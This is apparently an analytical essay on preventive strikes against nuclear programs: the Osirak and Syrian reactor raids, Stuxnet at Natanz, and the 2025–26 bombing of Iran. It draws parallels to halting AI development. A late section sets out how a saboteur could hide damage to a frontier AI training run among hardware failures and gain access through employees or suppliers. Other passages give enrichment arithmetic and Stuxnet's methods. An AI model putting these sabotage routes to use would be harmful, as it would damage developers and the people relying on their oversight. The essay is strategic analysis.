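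Hamza's testimony also underlies a disagreement about Iraq's nuclear program before the raid. Drawing on Hamza's memoir, Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that no weapons program existed before the raid, which is compatible with such an order only if little came of it.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and secret plans for 1,000. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb. Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year by 1997. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade after the raid, despite gross inefficiency.

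After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also tried a shortcut to a bomb. It planned to enrich about 14 kilograms of uranium from 80 to 93 percent in some 50 centrifuges, and to add the 12 kilograms of reactor fuel that France had supplied in 1980. Iraq still had that fuel after the raid destroyed the reactor. Some UN inspectors thought the plan could have produced an explosive device by mid-1991, though Reiter thinks several technical problems made that unlikely.

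### The case for the raid

Tamsett, whose 2004 article Reiter considers the best-argued defense of the raid, credits the raid for the fact that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. He argues that with the reactor gone and France unwilling to replace it, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which brought supply, scientific and engineering problems that it couldn't overcome. Enrichment also used resources that might have gone into a hidden plutonium reactor. Iraq began designing one, called Project 182, in 1985 and essentially abandoned it in 1988 because other work, especially enrichment, competed for the same resources. Tamsett adds that spreading scientists over secret sites made them harder to coordinate, and that the raid drew attention to Iraq and made foreign equipment harder to buy.

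Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, argues that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb during its war with Iran and the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections kept Saddam from ever getting one. On this account, a delay of only a few years could have been decisive, even if the raid also made Saddam more determined.

Reiter answers that Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms a year is far too high and that Iraq bought a lot abroad after 1981, including West German centrifuge technology. Project 182 is also weak support for Tamsett's argument. Iraq probably started it only because it had lost Osirak, planned to salvage parts from the wreck, and never got beyond theoretical studies. By 1991, Iraqi scientists also had not solved several problems of bomb design, such as how to shape the explosives that compress the core, and these would have delayed a bomb made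 with either material.

Each side relies on an assumption about what Iraq would have done if the reactor had survived. Tamsett and other defenders of the raid assume that Iraq would have outwitted the inspectors and extracted plutonium in the 1980s. Reiter thinks inspectors or the French would have prevented this. Braut-Hegghammer's history suggests that the program might have kept drifting. Even without the raid, Saddam might have turned to secret enrichment once inspections frustrated him. Reiter accepts this possibility but thinks the raid probably made it happen sooner.

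Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because all but the first predict it as well. The 1991 date also depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which was unrelated to the raid. Fields thinks that without the invasion Iraq could very possibly have had a nuclear capability by the mid-to-late 1990s, which would have made the raid look like a failure.

In *Osirak Revisited*, the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis (2005) reduces the dispute to a choice between facing a plutonium reactor under safeguards and facing a clandestine enrichment program, and says he would rather face the reactor. The evidence favors his choice, since Osirak would have been hard to use for weapons without being noticed, and the program that replaced it came within a few years of success. But Lewis overstates the Iraqi scientists' agreement when he writes that they unanimously denied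 Osirak was part of a secret weapons effort. In a 1998 article, Albright and Hamza claimed that the Iraqis thought they could evade the inspectors by withdrawing uranium between visits. The scientists who wrote memoirs also had reputations to protect.

### The building near Deir ez-Zor

Syria had much less nuclear experience than Iraq. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Syria Nuclear Overview*, Syria's only known working reactor was a very small Chinese-built research model, and the country had sought help abroad since the 1970s. In the early 2000s, it began constructing a large building near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, at a site also called al-Kibar, without telling the IAEA.

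In 2007 Israel took its evidence to Washington, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building. In his memoir *Decision Points*, Bush recalls that US intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had not found the other facilities needed to turn plutonium into a weapon. He therefore declined to attack and proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert thought this was too slow, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September.

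Israel said nothing officially. Syria protested the violation of its airspace but otherwise mostly kept quiet, so the public learned what had happened mainly through leaks from Israeli and US officials, according to NTI. Some outside experts doubted that the building had been a reactor. In 2008 US officials publicly accused Syria of building one with North Korean help and confirmed that Israel had destroyed it.

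Inspectors had to work from what was left. Syria removed equipment, then demolished and buried the rest within seven weeks. It told the IAEA that the building had been a missile facility, and allowed inspectors one visit to the site, in June 2008. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its main evidence was:

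- The building's size and layout matched those of North Korea's 25-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, and images taken just after the bombing showed what appeared to be a radiation shield, a containment structure and a pool for spent fuel.
- Pumps and pipes could carry enough river water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor and return it to the Euphrates. Syria said the pumps served a civilian water plant five kilometers away, but they were not connected to it until after the raid.
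- Samples contained graphite and processed natural uranium. Syria blamed the Israeli missiles for the uranium, which the IAEA thought improbable from the shape and distribution of the particles.
- Syria had added walls and roof sections that disguised the building's shape.

The IAEA regretted that it had not received information about the Syrian site in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts. In June 2011 the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. Israel acknowledged the 2007 raid in 2018.

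Much stronger evidence emerged after Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The IAEA took samples in 2024 at three locations linked to the bombed site, and those from one location contained processed uranium particles, some consistent with an early stage of fuel production (Arms Control Today, 2025). After the agency presented the results to Syrian officials in June 2025, the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave inspectors unrestricted access to sites in Syria. In July 2026 Syria disclosed a hidden store to the IAEA, and inspectors tore down walls to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were fuel rods. Excavation at the bombed site exposed cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, and the agency identified the plant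 where Syria had made the fuel (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*).

In September 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the Syrian reactor had been almost complete and lacked only its fuel (The Brussels Times, *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons*, 2026). A graphite reactor that runs on natural uranium makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. At 25 megawatts and 300 days of operation a year, the Syrian reactor would have made six or seven kilograms annually without any tampering with the core. That is more than most estimates for Osirak.

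US agencies doubted in 2007 that Syria had a weapons program because they hadn't found the other parts of one beyond the reactor. Inspectors have since visited a location where Syria planned to reprocess spent fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (2026). This supports Israel's reading of the project, but it doesn't prove that Syria had begun designing a bomb, and Grossi said that "intentions cannot be judged". The IAEA board closed the case on 9 September 2026, 19 years after the raid. Nobody outside a few governments could have checked Israel's claim before the raid, and inspectors couldn't confirm it until the Syrian government fell.

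### Why Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt

Israel's silence about the strike made it easier for Assad not to retaliate. It reduced the pressure on him to respond to a public humiliation, and retaliating would have contradicted his denial that there had been a reactor. It would also have drawn attention to what Israel had bombed and risked war with a stronger army. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on inference about Assad's motives.

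Rebuilding would have been difficult as well. Syria depended on North Korea for the reactor, the IAEA was investigating its cover story from 2008, and foreign intelligence services now knew what to look for. The IAEA found that after the raid Syria's atomic energy commission stopped deliveries of barite, a mineral that can strengthen radiation shielding in concrete, which suggests that Syria gave up construction. In 2011 an uprising against Assad turned into a civil war, which drained the state's resources and in which it lost control of much of the east.

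Assad kept the uranium, perhaps to preserve the option of another reactor, or perhaps only because he feared that declaring 73 tonnes of uranium metal would expose him. Braut-Hegghammer, writing in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* while Assad was still in power, expected any revival of his program to fail because personal dictators in weak states lack the institutions to manage a nuclear program, even with foreign help.

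Her argument also applies to Saddam, and it suggests that the Osirak raid may deserve less credit than its defenders give it. If mismanagement held back Iraq's enrichment program in the 1980s, it might also have held back a plutonium program.

### What the two raids have in common and where they differ

| | Iraq | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign supply | France built the reactor, supplied the fuel and declined to rebuild after the raid | North Korea helped with the reactor; Syria made the fuel itself |
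| Stage of construction | Unfinished, with about 12 kg of weapons-grade fuel delivered | Almost complete, with fuel made but not loaded |
| Publicity | Iraq had declared the reactor; Israel announced the raid | Syria hid the reactor; Israel stayed silent until 2018 |
| Resources | Oil income and a scientific staff that Saddam could expand | Little nuclear infrastructure and few specialists |
| Later wars | War with Iran until 1988, then defeat in 1991, after which UN inspectors dismantled the program | Civil war from 2011, ending in Assad's overthrow |
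| Response to the raid | Secret enrichment program within months | No known attempt to rebuild |

Two differences between the strikes may have mattered. Israel publicly celebrated the strike on Osirak, which gave Saddam a reason to prove that he could not be stopped, while Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened. Osirak was also a declared reactor, so bombing it meant that inspectors lost their view of Iraq's program, whereas they had no view of Syria's.

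Resources are an equally good explanation. Iraq could hire thousands of people and pay for several enrichment methods at once, even during a war, whereas Syria had to import most of what it needed. Iraq continued after losing a supplier because Saddam was willing to spend heavily on a different route. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

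The raids show that a small air force operation can destroy one unfinished reactor with few deaths and without starting a war. They don't show whether bombing alone would have kept either country from building a bomb over 20 years, because defeat in 1991 ended Iraq's program and civil war made a Syrian revival much less likely. The uranium survived in both countries, as copies of an AI model's weights could survive a strike on a data center.

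### The Begin doctrine

Begin's decision set a precedent for Israeli policy. The Begin doctrine, as it is now called, commits Israel to preventing hostile states in its region from acquiring nuclear weapons, by force if necessary. Olmert's decision to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007 suggests that the policy outlasted Begin, though Olmert first asked the United States to do it.

The doctrine has a mixed record at best as a deterrent. Syria began its reactor some two decades after Osirak, with good reason to expect an attack if Israel found it, so it hid the building. A government that wants a civilian program also can't count on being spared under the doctrine, since the first reactor Israel bombed, Iraq's, was declared and inspected.

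The doctrine also doesn't transfer easily to other attackers and targets. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria was far weaker than Israel. When Americans discussed a similar strike on North Korea, General Gary Luck warned, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south". According to Reiter, Iraq, North Korea and Iran all learned from the 1981 raid to spread out and hide their nuclear facilities, which left fewer programs that an attacker could cripple by destroying one building.

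## Covert sabotage of equipment: Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran built its main enrichment plant underground near Natanz and installed thousands of centrifuges there. The plant had no reactor core to destroy, and Iran could make new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke. Between about 2007 and 2010, the Stuxnet worm attacked the centrifuges from inside the plant's control systems. It strained them until some broke, while the control-room displays looked normal, so Iran's engineers had reason to blame their own work. Outsiders can check the effect more easily than with most sabotage because the IAEA had cameras on the plant's doors.

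### Who built it

Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged building Stuxnet. The fullest account of its origins comes from David Sanger of *The New York Times*, who reported in June 2012 that President George W. Bush had started the operation, code-named Olympic Games, that Barack Obama had expanded it, and that Israel was a partner. Sanger's sources were anonymous officials with an interest in claiming a success, but the US government treated the disclosure as a real leak. James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Obama pardoned him a few months later.

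The code also suggests that a state was responsible. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that the normal running speed in the code matched that of the IR-1, the centrifuge Iran used at Natanz. The code searched for particular models of power equipment. Officials close to the IAEA said the agency didn't know which models Natanz had, so if the plant was the target, the programmers knew more about its equipment than the inspectors did. The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argued that the attackers must have rehearsed on a working group of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. Few governments could have built such a test plant, though this evidence alone would not identify which one did.

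### Slowing the plant instead of wrecking it

Before Stuxnet, foreign intelligence agents reportedly damaged power units that Iran had bought in Turkey for its centrifuges, with limited effect. Stuxnet sabotaged equipment through software instead. According to Sanger, Washington also wanted to convince Israel that the sabotage was working, so that Israel would not bomb Iran.

Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon". The attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but they chose to shorten the machines' lives. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 ready to start. Langner estimates that destroying every running machine would have set Iran back no more than two years, the same delay he attributes to Stuxnet, and that Iran's engineers would easily have found the cause. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981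 and still built a bomb. A long run of unexplained failures also had the advantage of making the engineers doubt their own competence.

Stuxnet's limited damage may not have been intended, but two features of the code support Langner. One version monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before it caused a catastrophe, and a later version left the plant's protection system working when it could have disabled it. Albright and colleagues were more cautious, concluding that Stuxnet failed if its aim was to destroy all the centrifuges, but may have succeeded for a while if its aim was to break some of them and stay hidden.

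The evidence that Iranian engineers lost confidence is thin. Sanger reported talk at the IAEA that Iran no longer trusted its instruments and had posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. Langner notes that Iran took over ten years to do what Pakistan did in two. Most of that delay came before Stuxnet, so it mainly shows that Iran's engineers already had many failures to explain.

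### Reaching an isolated plant

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the code in. An early version could spread only if a person installed it on an engineer's computer or handed over a USB stick with an infected file. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had given the attackers inside access.

The attackers seem to have lost that access by 2009, since that year they released a version that could copy itself between computers on a shared network and onto USB sticks. The security company Symantec found that they aimed it at organizations with a presence in Iran, in five waves between June 2009 and May 2010. Langner thinks contractors then unknowingly carried it into the plant on their laptops, which were less well protected than Natanz and which they were allowed to connect to its equipment. The code also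 spread to computers that had nothing to do with the targeted equipment, but it did no physical damage there.

The two versions damaged centrifuges in different ways. The IR-1 centrifuge was so unreliable that Iran had built a system to shut off failing machines while their neighbours kept running. The early version interfered with that system so that gas pressure rose and put extra stress on the rotors. It recorded normal readings beforehand and replayed them to the operators during the attack.

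The 2009 version changed the speed of the rotors about once a month. In one attack it ran them far too fast for fifteen minutes. In the next it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, passing through speeds at which a rotor vibrates and can break. It also stopped the plant's own program from updating the recorded speeds, so a display would have kept showing the last normal ones. Many accounts wrongly say that it replayed old readings. Langner considers this version much cruder and thinks staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

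### The centrifuges inspectors counted

Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009, its most up to then. Over about six months from late 2009, IAEA cameras recorded workers removing broken machines and bringing in hundreds of replacements. European diplomats put the number removed at 900 to 1,000, according to Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*.

Stuxnet cannot have caused all of those losses. Officials close to the IAEA said that as many as 10 percent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. At that rate the plant would have lost about 430 in six months, leaving roughly 500 unexplained. Inspectors who examined the broken machines could not tell why they had failed, and Iran said it was replacing machines that had stood idle and needed refurbishing. In November 2010, however, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software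 had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Most of the visible trouble was in one section of the plant, module A26. It had 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, with 164 machines in each. Albright and colleagues compiled these figures from IAEA reports.

| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Out of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
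| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Eleven cascades contain 1,804 centrifuges, far more than Iran removed. Sanger's sources explained the difference by saying that after a few machines failed, the Iranians would shut down a whole cascade to look for sabotage. The table also shows why the breakdown that winter did not reduce output. The cascades that Iran disconnected had not been enriching uranium in November, and the six that were enriching kept going. Production was lost earlier, when the number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 to 6, and that decline began before the cameras recorded anything unusual.

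Albright and colleagues considered other causes for the failures, such as a bad batch of parts, but that wouldn't easily explain why module A26 had run well until mid-2009. Stuxnet also doesn't easily explain why the neighbouring module, A24, had almost no visible trouble, unless Iran replaced A24's broken machines very quickly or the code never reached that module. Langner says nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers were infected. Stuxnet is the best explanation for the excess failures, but the evidence is circumstantial.

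Production of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power reactors, rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010. It then stayed steady until August, though Iran had to feed in proportionally more uranium for the same output. In mid-November Iran briefly stopped enrichment at the plant without saying why. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, reported that output had reached about 150 kilograms a month, but that this took 5,860 centrifuges, a disproportionate increase over the year before.

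### Estimates of the delay

The security company Kaspersky Lab gave the highest estimate, that Stuxnet might have set back an Iranian bomb by five years or more. Ivanka Barzashka gave the lowest in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), judging that Stuxnet may have benefited Iran on balance. She pointed out that the plant's performance had improved every year, including during the attack. Jon Lindsay, who studies cyber conflict, took a position closer to hers in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013).

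| Who made the estimate | Effect on Iran's program |
|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab | Five years or more |
| US officials, as reported by Sanger | 18 months to two years |
| Langner | Two years |
| Albright's institute, in a 2011 draft that Warrick quoted | Slower expansion in 2010, but no delay in stockpiling low-enriched uranium |
| Lindsay | A temporary slowdown in enrichment at best |
| Barzashka | No setback |

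Barzashka compared each year's output with the year before, while the US officials compared Iran's progress with what they thought it would have achieved without the attack. Output could have risen even if the attack slowed the program, and Barzashka conceded that growth might otherwise have been faster.

The IAEA counted about 30 cascades enriching uranium in mid-2009, 18 in A24 and 12 in A26, and 23 or 24 from November 2009 to August 2010. If Stuxnet caused the whole drop, Iran lost roughly a fifth of its capacity for ten months, or about two months of production. If Iran would otherwise have been running all 54 cascades it had installed or was installing in November 2009, the loss was between five and six months of production. An estimate of a two-year delay is probably too high, because it requires large effects that the counts don't measure, such as Iran postponing later expansion for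 fear of another attack.

The attack was also poorly timed, because Iran was not about to build a bomb in 2009 or 2010 and even a real delay would not have averted an urgent threat. Barzashka argued, in a passage Firstpost quoted, that the same attack could have gained valuable time if Iran had already begun producing weapons-grade material. But waiting for that moment risks someone finding the code first.

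### What the attackers paid

An unidentified person submitted a sample of the early version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007. Nobody recognized it as a weapon then, but the date means that the attackers had already spent some time collecting information and testing the code. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in its cascades, which by itself would have made the early version useless.

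Researchers at VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security company, identified the malware on 17 June 2010 (Shakarian, *Stuxnet*, 2011). By then it was spreading far outside Iran, and it eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers. Langner thinks contractors carried it to their other clients, and he rejects the popular story that it escaped because of a programming error. He also thinks the attackers expected it to spread, because the code reported back from the computers it infected. The attackers had no way to switch it off inside the plant, and in August 2010 Iran blocked the servers they had used to monitor and update it. If Washington had wanted to trade a halt for concessions, it could not have stopped the malware without telling Iran where to look.

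After Stuxnet was discovered, Iran protected its plants more carefully, which made the method hard to use again at Natanz, but other attackers could still learn from it. Lindsay concludes that cyberattacks of this kind slightly favour strong states over weak ones, because turning code into a working weapon is complicated. Langner agrees that Stuxnet needed a state's resources for intelligence and testing. But he warns that less careful attackers could use the same techniques on power stations and chemical plants, which use standard equipment and are easier to reach than a secret enrichment plant.

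Iran expanded its own cyber operations in the following years. In August 2012 malware called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and US officials blamed Iran. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians with flooding the websites of American banks with traffic between 2011 and 2013. It said they worked for companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and accused one of breaking into the control system of a small dam in New York State. Stuxnet probably encouraged this expansion, but Iranian hackers were already active before 2010, and US financial sanctions gave Iran another motive to attack banks.

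Sabotage at Natanz continued after Stuxnet. An explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, and another explosion in April 2021 caused a blackout and damaged centrifuges, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Within a week of the blackout, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, far closer to weapons grade than before. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed the site.

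### Whether sabotage bought time for diplomacy

The strongest evidence for this claim is that Israel did not bomb Iran in the years after Stuxnet, and that Iran signed an interim agreement limiting its program in November 2013. In January 2011 the outgoing head of Israeli intelligence estimated that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015. That estimate weakened the case for an immediate attack, whether or not Stuxnet had caused the delay. The sabotage may therefore have helped diplomacy by making foreign governments think they had more time, even if it set Iran back only a few months. Barzashka thought the same belief helped Iran, which could make progress while other governments thought it had suffered a major setback.

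Iran also benefited from the time. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. Iran therefore entered the negotiations in a much stronger bargaining position than it had before the attack. Severe sanctions on its oil exports and banks, and the election of a new president in 2013, explain its willingness to negotiate better than Stuxnet does.

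The 2015 nuclear agreement took about 13,000 centrifuges out of service, roughly thirteen times as many as Iran removed during the Stuxnet episode. It also cut Iran's uranium stockpile by about 98 percent. Stuxnet may have helped keep a deal possible by discouraging an Israeli attack, but there is little sign that it made Iran more willing to accept one.

### The conditions that made it possible

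The table sets what the attackers had at Natanz beside what a saboteur would find in the training run of a frontier AI model.

| Condition | At Natanz | In an AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures that could hide sabotage | As many as a tenth of the centrifuges broke in a normal year | Hardware fails often; Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model |
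| Detailed knowledge of the target | A centrifuge design that Pakistan had already used, and information that inspectors lacked | Developers write much of their own training software and keep changing it |
| Something to practise on | A working copy of the plant's cascades | Similar chips are on sale, but the developer's software is private |
| A way in | Contractors with laptops and USB sticks | Employees, cloud suppliers and shared software; many systems are also connected to the internet |
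| Operators who trusted their instruments | Displays showed normal readings during an attack | Developers test a model repeatedly during training, though slight damage might look like a disappointing result |
| Information about the effect | The IAEA published counts of centrifuges every few months | No inspectors publish anything comparable |
| Time | Iran ran the same type of centrifuge for years | The main part of a run lasts weeks or months |

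The biggest difference between Stuxnet and sabotage of an AI training run is time. The Stuxnet attackers could study a plant for years, try one method and then replace it with another, because Iran kept operating the same centrifuges. A saboteur who started preparing when a rival's training run began would probably be too late, so they would need access to the developer's systems long before there was a dangerous model to stop.

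## Bombing a dispersed program: Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iraq and Syria each depended on one reactor, which a single raid destroyed. By June 2025 Iran had 22 declared nuclear facilities, several of them underground, and could build most of the equipment needed to replace them. Israel and the United States bombed the program for twelve days that month and again in a wider war that began in February 2026. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants whose locations were known. As far as anyone outside Iran can tell, they did not destroy the uranium Iran had already enriched to near weapons grade, and no inspector has seen it since the bombing began in June 2025.

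### The program on 12 June 2025

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60 percent. In 2025 the enrichment program relied on three sites. Natanz had the large underground plant that Stuxnet had attacked and a smaller pilot plant above ground. Fordow, under 80 to 90 meters of mountain near Qom, made most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. At Isfahan, Iran converted uranium into the gas that centrifuges need and stored part of its enriched stock in tunnels.

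According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium and estimated the rest from operating records. Iran was adding about 36 kilograms a month to this 60 percent stock. Uranium enriched to that level has almost no civilian use, and no other state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has produced it.

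Inspectors already had an incomplete view of Iran's program. In February 2021 Iran shut them out of the workshops that make centrifuges and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given them wider access. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several places. Western officials suspect that the material came from a secret weapons program that ended in 2003. Also on 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an immediate inspection, which the agency planned for the next day.

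### The case for attacking and the evidence against it

Israel attacked early on 13 June. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons, and could have one within a year or even a few months. He also cited Iran's growing stock of ballistic missiles. Israel also had reason to act then because it had damaged Iran's air defenses in 2024 and could expect them to recover.

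The United States had been negotiating with Iran since April, and the two governments had scheduled another round for 15 June in Oman. President Donald Trump wanted Iran to give up enrichment, and Iran refused. When he ordered American bombers to join the attack on 22 June, he said the aim was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and end the nuclear threat.

US intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. Trump said in June that she was wrong. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one, which did not contradict her testimony about what Iran had decided. The IAEA had reported on 31 May that it had no credible indications of an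 ongoing weapons program like the earlier one, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, said after the attack began that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

These statements undercut Netanyahu's claim that Iran had begun to build a weapon. They don't undercut the simpler claim, largely accepted by US agencies and the IAEA, that Iran could produce weapons-grade material faster than outsiders might respond. A government that fears this capability can decide to attack without any evidence of an order to build a bomb, which is what makes the 2025 strikes preventive.

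### Twelve days in June

Israel's first strikes at Natanz destroyed the above-ground pilot plant and the electrical supply to the underground halls, including the backup generators. A centrifuge that suddenly loses power can wreck itself as it slows. Grossi thought it very likely that the roughly 15,000 machines underground were severely damaged or destroyed, and the IAEA later found signs that bombs had also hit the halls directly. The United States dropped two more bombs on Natanz on 22 June.

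Fordow was too deep for Israel's weapons. The United States had developed the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator for targets like this. The bomb weighs about 13.6 tonnes, and the B-2 is the only aircraft that carries it in service. Seven B-2s flew from Missouri and dropped twelve of the bombs on Fordow, six at each of two ventilation shafts. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first bomb at each shaft removed a concrete cover, the next four went down the opening, and the sixth was a spare. Satellite images taken just before the raid showed trucks at Fordow's entrance, but nobody has established what they carried.

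At Isfahan, Israeli aircraft and American cruise missiles hit the surface buildings, including the conversion plant and a facility for turning enriched uranium into metal, a necessary step in making a bomb core. The United States did not use its largest bombs on the tunnels, reportedly because Caine thought the tunnels were too deep for them. The missiles damaged the entrances instead.

Israel also bombed centrifuge-parts workshops and an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab that could have produced plutonium for a weapon. By its own count, it killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, many of them at home. Some had worked on the weapons program before 2003. Their deaths probably deprived Iran of experience that would be hard to replace quickly, especially in weapon design, but Iran has trained nuclear engineers for decades and keeps documents. Nobody has published a credible estimate of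 how long the killings delayed Iran's nuclear program.

Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones at Israel. On 23 June it retaliated for the American raid by attacking a US base in Qatar, after giving warning, and killed nobody. A ceasefire took hold the next day. Iran reported over 1,000 dead, and about 30 people died in Israel. Iran also retaliated politically against the IAEA, accusing its director general of bias (Alvira 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

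### Estimates of the delay

Officials disagreed about the damage almost at once, and some of them commented before they had good evidence.

| Date (2025) | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Gideon Sa'ar, Israel's foreign minister, before the US strikes | A bomb delayed by at least two or three years |
| 21 June, Washington time | Donald Trump | Main enrichment sites "completely and totally obliterated" |
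| 24 June (leaked) | US Defense Intelligence Agency, preliminary and with low confidence | A few months |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |
| 25 June | John Ratcliffe, CIA director | Key facilities destroyed that would take years to rebuild |
| 28 June | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Some enrichment could restart within months |
| 2 July | Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | One to two years, probably closer to two |

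Some of these estimates are compatible because they concern different things. Grossi estimated when Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges running again, while Ratcliffe estimated how long Iran would need to rebuild its large plants. Iran could restart enrichment in a small hall within months and still need years to recover the capacity it lost. The Israeli commission said the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material.

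The estimates also came from people with a stake in the answer. The Israeli and American governments wanted to show that the attack had worked, and the administration criticized the leaked assessment because it contradicted the president. That assessment was weak evidence too, since analysts wrote it from early images within days of the strikes. In late 2025 the administration's National Security Strategy said only that the strikes had "significantly degraded" the program.

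Events since then favor the longer estimates, at least for enrichment. Iranian officials said in late 2025 that damage at Natanz and Fordow had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Grossi saw no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. But the estimates describe how long Iran would need if it tried to rebuild. If Iran held back because it feared another attack or was working elsewhere, the sixteen months without repairs don't measure the damage.

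### What the surviving uranium is worth

The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the amount in about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, so 440.9 kilograms contains about 10.5 significant quantities. Grossi put the number at up to ten bombs, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*.

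That division leaves out the uranium-235 lost to waste when Iran enriches the material further. If the waste still contains 20 percent uranium-235, Iran would need about 49 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium for each bomb, so the stock would be enough for nine.

The step from 60 to 90 percent enrichment is small because little uranium-238 is left to remove. At 60 percent, only about 0.7 kilograms of it remain for each kilogram of uranium-235, and the plant has already removed more than 99 percent of the uranium-238 it must remove to reach 90 percent.

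Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Iran's IR-6 centrifuge can do roughly 5 units a year, so a cascade of 174 does about 870. The table uses the standard formula to show what it would take for such a cascade to make 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent from each starting material. The calculation uses waste containing 0.3, 1, 5 and 20 percent uranium-235, respectively. Real times would be longer because it also uses perfect efficiency.

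| Starting material | Iran's stock as gas, 13 June 2025 | Needed for one bomb | Separative work units | Time for one cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | Not part of the enriched stock | 6,060 kg | 5,360 | About 6 years |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 620 kg | 1,070 | About 15 months |
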